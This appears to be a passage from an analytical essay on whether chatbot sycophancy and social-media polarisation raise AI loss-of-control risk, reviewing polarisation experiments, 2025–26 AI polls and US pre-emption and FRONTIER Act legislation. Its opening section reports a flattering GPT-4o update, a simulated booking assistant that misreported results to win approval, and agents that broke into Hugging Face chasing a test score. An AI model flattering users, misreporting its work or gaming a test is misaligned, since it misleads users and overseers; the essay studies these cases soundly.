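Each method has weaknesses, however. OpenAI's written guidelines already discouraged flattery when the GPT-4o update made the model more flattering, and the company's tests missed the problem. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, tests also missed harm aimed at a small minority of users. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering model, so a company that trains its chatbot to be candid may lose users to a competitor that doesn't. AI companies have better tools than the social media platforms had, but a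 similar commercial reason not to use them fully.

The case for a shared mechanism is fairly strong for chatbots. The GPT-4o update reached real users, and OpenAI suspected that training on their approval had helped cause the model's sycophancy. But OpenAI quickly reversed the update, which suggests that the failure is easier to correct when it is obvious and embarrasses the company. A slight bias towards agreement, which most users enjoy, could last much longer.

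Agents can go wrong in other ways. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why training might lead a system to deceive people. These include a badly chosen reward, as with feeds, but the system may also copy deception from human writing or learn the wrong goal from a reasonable reward. A robot trained only in mazes with the exit on the right, for example, may learn to turn right instead of looking for the exit. A better measure of what users want would not prevent the last two failures.

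The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a test score, not a user's approval. Their case supports the general lesson about proxy objectives, but not the narrower one about human reactions. The simulated booking assistant fits both lessons better, because it used software on a customer's behalf and earned approval by misreporting the result. Such misreporting could become a larger problem as people give agents longer jobs and check only the final report. Developers can avoid some of it by rewarding the booking itself instead of the customer's reaction, but only when they can reliably check the result.

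## Whether polarisation weakens the ability to govern AI

If competition discourages AI companies from correcting their systems, much depends on whether governments can make them do it. Some writers, including Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, fear that social media is making governments less able to act. Their argument has four links:

1. Feeds make people more hostile to their political opponents.
2. This hostility makes it harder for a country to reach collective decisions.
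3. As a result, governments regulate AI badly or not at all.
4. Bad or missing regulation makes loss of control more likely.

Experiments only modestly support the first link, and nobody has measured how feeds affect a whole society. The evidence for the other links comes from politics, mostly in the United States.

### Hostility and democratic rules

Druckman, Green and Iyengar (2023) review the research in *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* and find "scant evidence" of a direct link between voters' hostility towards the other party and the erosion of democracy. They begin by contrasting Al Gore, who conceded the 2000 presidential election after losing Florida by 537 votes, with Donald Trump, who refused to accept a much clearer defeat in 2020. Hostility between the parties grew a great deal between those elections, but they think erosion depends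 mostly on what political leaders do.

Surveys had suggested otherwise. *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues, 2021) found that Americans who were more hostile to the other party were less supportive of norms such as checks and balances. The data came from Donald Trump's first presidency, and the relationship became very small when researchers added data from Joe Biden's. A correlation also can't show whether hostility weakens support for democracy or something else, such as ideology, affects both.

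Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, tested this by changing how hostile participants were towards the other party. In four of their five experiments, participants played a game with a partner they believed to be from that party. The partner could send the participant some money, which tripled in value, and the participant then decided how much to send back. Some participants had a partner who sent a large share in all three rounds, while others had one who sent nothing.

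People who met the generous partner felt much warmer towards the other party and were more comfortable with the idea of mixing with its supporters. But they were no more likely to support democratic norms, to judge their own representatives by their voting records, or to approve of bipartisan work. The fifth experiment reduced hostility in a different way and again found no effect on support for democratic norms.

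These experiments mostly made people less hostile and measured the results straight away. They don't show what happens when hostility increases or lasts for decades. Jan Voelkel led an experiment that tested nearly two dozen ways of reducing hostility and found that people became less willing to vote for undemocratic candidates from their own party. Druckman and colleagues also discuss this experiment, but do not try to reconcile the two results.

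Studies outside the United States have found more harm. *Affective polarization and democratic erosion* describes an experiment in Chile two weeks before the 2022 vote on a new constitution. The researchers briefly made some people more hostile, and those people became much less supportive of democracy. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes a larger experiment in nine democracies. The political scientist Lars Erik Berntzen and his colleagues told a third of the participants that supporters of rival parties have a lot in common, and asked them to list three similarities.

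This warmed people's feelings towards their opponents by 3 to 10 points out of 100 in most of the countries. In Britain, Germany, Poland and Sweden, people also became less willing to discriminate against opponents, and at least one of their attitudes to the political system improved. The exercise had little clear effect in the United States. Berntzen suggests that American hostility may be too entrenched for such a short exercise to reduce, in which case the result doesn't show that the hostility is harmless. That is a fair caution about his experiment, but it doesn't explain Broockman and colleagues' results, because they reduced Americans' hostility and still found no effect on democratic norms.

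### Compromise and trust

A country can respect every democratic rule and still fail to pass a law on AI, so for AI policy it matters more whether hostility prevents compromise. Druckman and colleagues are more worried about this, and think hostility has probably made American government work less well.

People who are more hostile to the other party are more likely to oppose compromise, especially when their own party has to give something up. A politician whose voters feel this way gains little by making a deal. These voters are also more likely to believe false claims that make their side look good, and they tend to trust the government only when their party runs it.

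The COVID-19 pandemic is the nearest thing to a test of how polarisation affects governing in an emergency. Druckman and other researchers had measured Democrats' and Republicans' hostility toward each other before the pandemic began, so the pandemic can't have caused it. The most hostile Democrats and Republicans went on to disagree most about policies such as stay-at-home orders, though they may also have differed from other people in other ways, such as how closely they followed politics.

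Experiments on compromise have also had mixed results. Voelkel's team found that reducing hostility made people more open to it, while Broockman and colleagues found no change in support for bipartisanship. In Berntzen's experiment, the improvement across all nine countries was too small to distinguish from chance. The second link is therefore plausible when it concerns law-making, but fairly weak when it concerns support for democracy. There is better evidence that hostility makes people avoid and distrust one another, which could make cooperation harder in the long run.

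### Whether voters split over AI

The pandemic example suggests that hostility does most damage once the parties have taken opposite sides on an issue. American voters have not yet split by party on AI. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, but by 2025 the difference had almost disappeared (Tech Brew, 2025). Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 58% of Americans in another 2025 poll supported strict regulation of AI. The researchers expected more support from Democrats, who usually favour stricter regulation of business, but found no partisan divide.

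Polls in 2026 also found broad agreement that the government should act. They include a Vanderbilt University poll reported in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) and a survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* reports on a poll that asked directly about loss of control. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* and the Pew Research Center (2026) found that the parties were further apart on foreign policy.

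| View | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour regulating AI | 56% | 61% | Axios |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Congress should address loss of control | 87% | 82% | Tech.co |
| Safety tests should be compulsory before release | 72% | 72% | Tech.co |
| US should coordinate with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | Fox News |
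| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | 34% | 54% | Pew Research Center |

The 24-point gap in Annenberg's survey is the largest in the table, but a majority of Republicans still thought the government had done too little. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on eight issues. AI regulation divided the parties least, but 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better on it. People who agree about the policy may therefore still disagree about who should carry it out.

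Trust in government shows the same pattern. By February 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Republicans held the White House and Congress at the time, so the shift fits the finding that people trust government when their own party runs it. The Next Web reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively.

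People can tell a pollster that AI should have an off switch without giving anything up, and few of these questions mentioned any disadvantage of regulation. The agreement may also be temporary. Annenberg's researchers suggest that AI may divide people less because it is a new political issue without established party lines.

### What Congress did and did not pass

The most important dispute in Congress has been over pre-emption, or whether a federal law should override state AI laws. Technology companies have lobbied for it, arguing that different rules in each state would hold back American AI. In 2025 the Senate rejected a broad version by 99 votes to 1, so party division can't explain the result. That December, Trump signed an order to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws his administration considered too burdensome. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle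 Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed the order.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft law. The largest AI developers would have to publish safety plans and let independent auditors check every six months that the developers were following them, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The plans would have to cover severe risks, including harmful actions that an AI system takes without meaningful human oversight. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

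The draft covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees could have claimed a say, so its sponsors split it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills got through the science committee in July, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September. The main safety provisions, now called the FRONTIER Act, were waiting for a hearing in another committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

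Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one and to require audits when AI systems help build new ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. By 1 December, Congress had not passed the act.

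The federal government has taken some action. In June Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their models for a voluntary security review, according to the Star-Telegram. States have done more. California, New York and Illinois have safety laws for the most advanced models, and Connecticut passed an AI bill in May with support from both parties.

### Party division, lobbying or rivalry

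Lobbying explains some of this better than party division does. Companies want pre-emption, which Saxena reports is the most unpopular part of the draft. Combining it with safety rules gives companies a reason to accept the rules, but gives states and safety groups a reason to oppose the whole package. This disagreement could block a law even if the two parties liked each other. But the companies have not got pre-emption either, so lobbying has been more effective at preventing new rules than at replacing existing ones.

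Rivalry with China has had mixed effects on efforts to govern AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) reports that supporters of pre-emption argue a patchwork of state laws would make American AI less competitive. That is an argument for lighter rules on developers. But the rivalry has also brought the parties together over restricting sales of advanced chips to China. In November the Republican House speaker and the Democratic House leader both supported adding such restrictions to the annual defence bill.

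Part of the argument that party division weakens AI governance has nothing to do with AI itself. When Congress spends its time on investigations and threatened vetoes, it has less time for issues on which its members agree. Some of the delay also comes from rivalry within parties. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

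Party division is likely to matter more from January 2027. Trump has vowed to veto legislation from the new Congress, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats have at least 259 votes in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republicans to reach 290 in a full House and 11 to reach 67 in the Senate. If Republican voters regard cooperation with Democrats as betrayal, those Republican votes will be hard to get, even for a policy that most Republican voters support.

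So far, slow committees and the dispute over state laws explain the outcome better than voters' hostility does. That judgement covers one country over about two years, and nobody can observe how a less polarised Congress would have dealt with the same bills.

### Distrust and warnings

Polarisation and social media could also make loss of control less likely. For example, a distrustful public might be slower to hand decisions over to AI.

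Distrust of AI hasn't stopped people from using it. In February 2026 more Americans expected AI to harm society than to benefit it, yet about half of adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily, according to the Pew Research Center. People may be more careful about letting AI decide who gets a loan than about asking a chatbot for a recipe. But distrust of political opponents may have a different effect from distrust of AI, because someone who thinks every journalist and official is on the other side may be more willing to let a machine decide.

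Social media has also spread warnings about AI. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* describes safety groups recruiting online content creators, whose viral videos could cause trouble for industry-funded campaign groups that want few restrictions. A feed that favours alarming posts may be better at drawing attention to AI risk than at informing people about it. The same article says most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to all of humanity.

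Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in November. Some of them were probably thinking about electricity bills, since many Americans oppose new data centres near their homes. The poll strongly suggests that a polarised public can still pay attention to AI, though it doesn't show that social media changed anyone's vote.

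### Whether regulation would keep AI under control

Nobody has yet lost control of AI in the Safety Report's sense, so the fourth link is the hardest to test. The break-in at Hugging Face offers some indirect evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think known methods would have prevented it, so a law requiring companies to use those methods might have prevented it too.

The FRONTIER Act might not have been enough. The break-in lasted three days, so an audit every six months would have helped only if the auditors had noticed beforehand that OpenAI's test environment was insecure. More capable agents may also need controls that nobody has invented yet. And an American law would not directly bind developers abroad, so the parties' disagreement about working with other countries matters more than their agreement about safety tests.

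Regulation reduces the risk only to the extent that it makes companies take effective precautions they would otherwise skip. Some companies might take the same precautions without a law, but competition strongly discourages caution, so regulation seems likely to have this effect on at least some of them. The size of the benefit depends on what the law requires.

### Four uncertain links

A chain of uncertain links is weaker than any one of them, because every link has to hold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four has a 60% chance of being true and that they are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds reveals nothing about the others. Then the chance that all four hold is:

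0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.13, or about 13%

Someone could therefore think each step is more likely than not and still have good reason to doubt the whole argument. The 13% is the chance that this route exists, not the chance of losing control of AI.

The links may not be independent, though. Weak institutions could make a country more vulnerable to divisive media, worse at compromise and worse at regulating AI. Suppose a country has a 50% chance of having weak institutions, and each link has a 90% chance of holding if it does and a 30% chance if it doesn't.

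| | Weak institutions | Strong institutions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each link holds | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that all four hold | 66% | 1% | 33% |

Each link still has an average chance of 60%, but the chance that all four hold rises from 13% to 33%. Dependence can also lower that chance. If AI became dangerous enough for bad regulation to matter much, the danger might be obvious enough to unite the parties, so the fourth link would be most likely to hold when the third was least likely to.

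A link can also be real but small. The alternative feeds that Stray and colleagues tested narrowed the roughly 50-degree gap between Americans' ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, or 3%. In the earlier invented example, polarisation raised the risk of losing control from 9% to 11%. If feeds accounted for 3% of that increase, they would add 0.06 percentage points. Feeds could have a much larger effect on society as a whole, but that claim would need evidence.

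Feeds and other AI systems might also weaken government without making people more hostile. X's ranking moved some users' opinions to the right without noticeably changing how they felt about their opponents, and a shift like that could affect who writes AI policy. Large numbers of AI-written submissions could also overwhelm public consultations and the agencies that enforce that policy. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions that, even without AI, activists sent local election offices so many public records requests after the 2020 election that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections.
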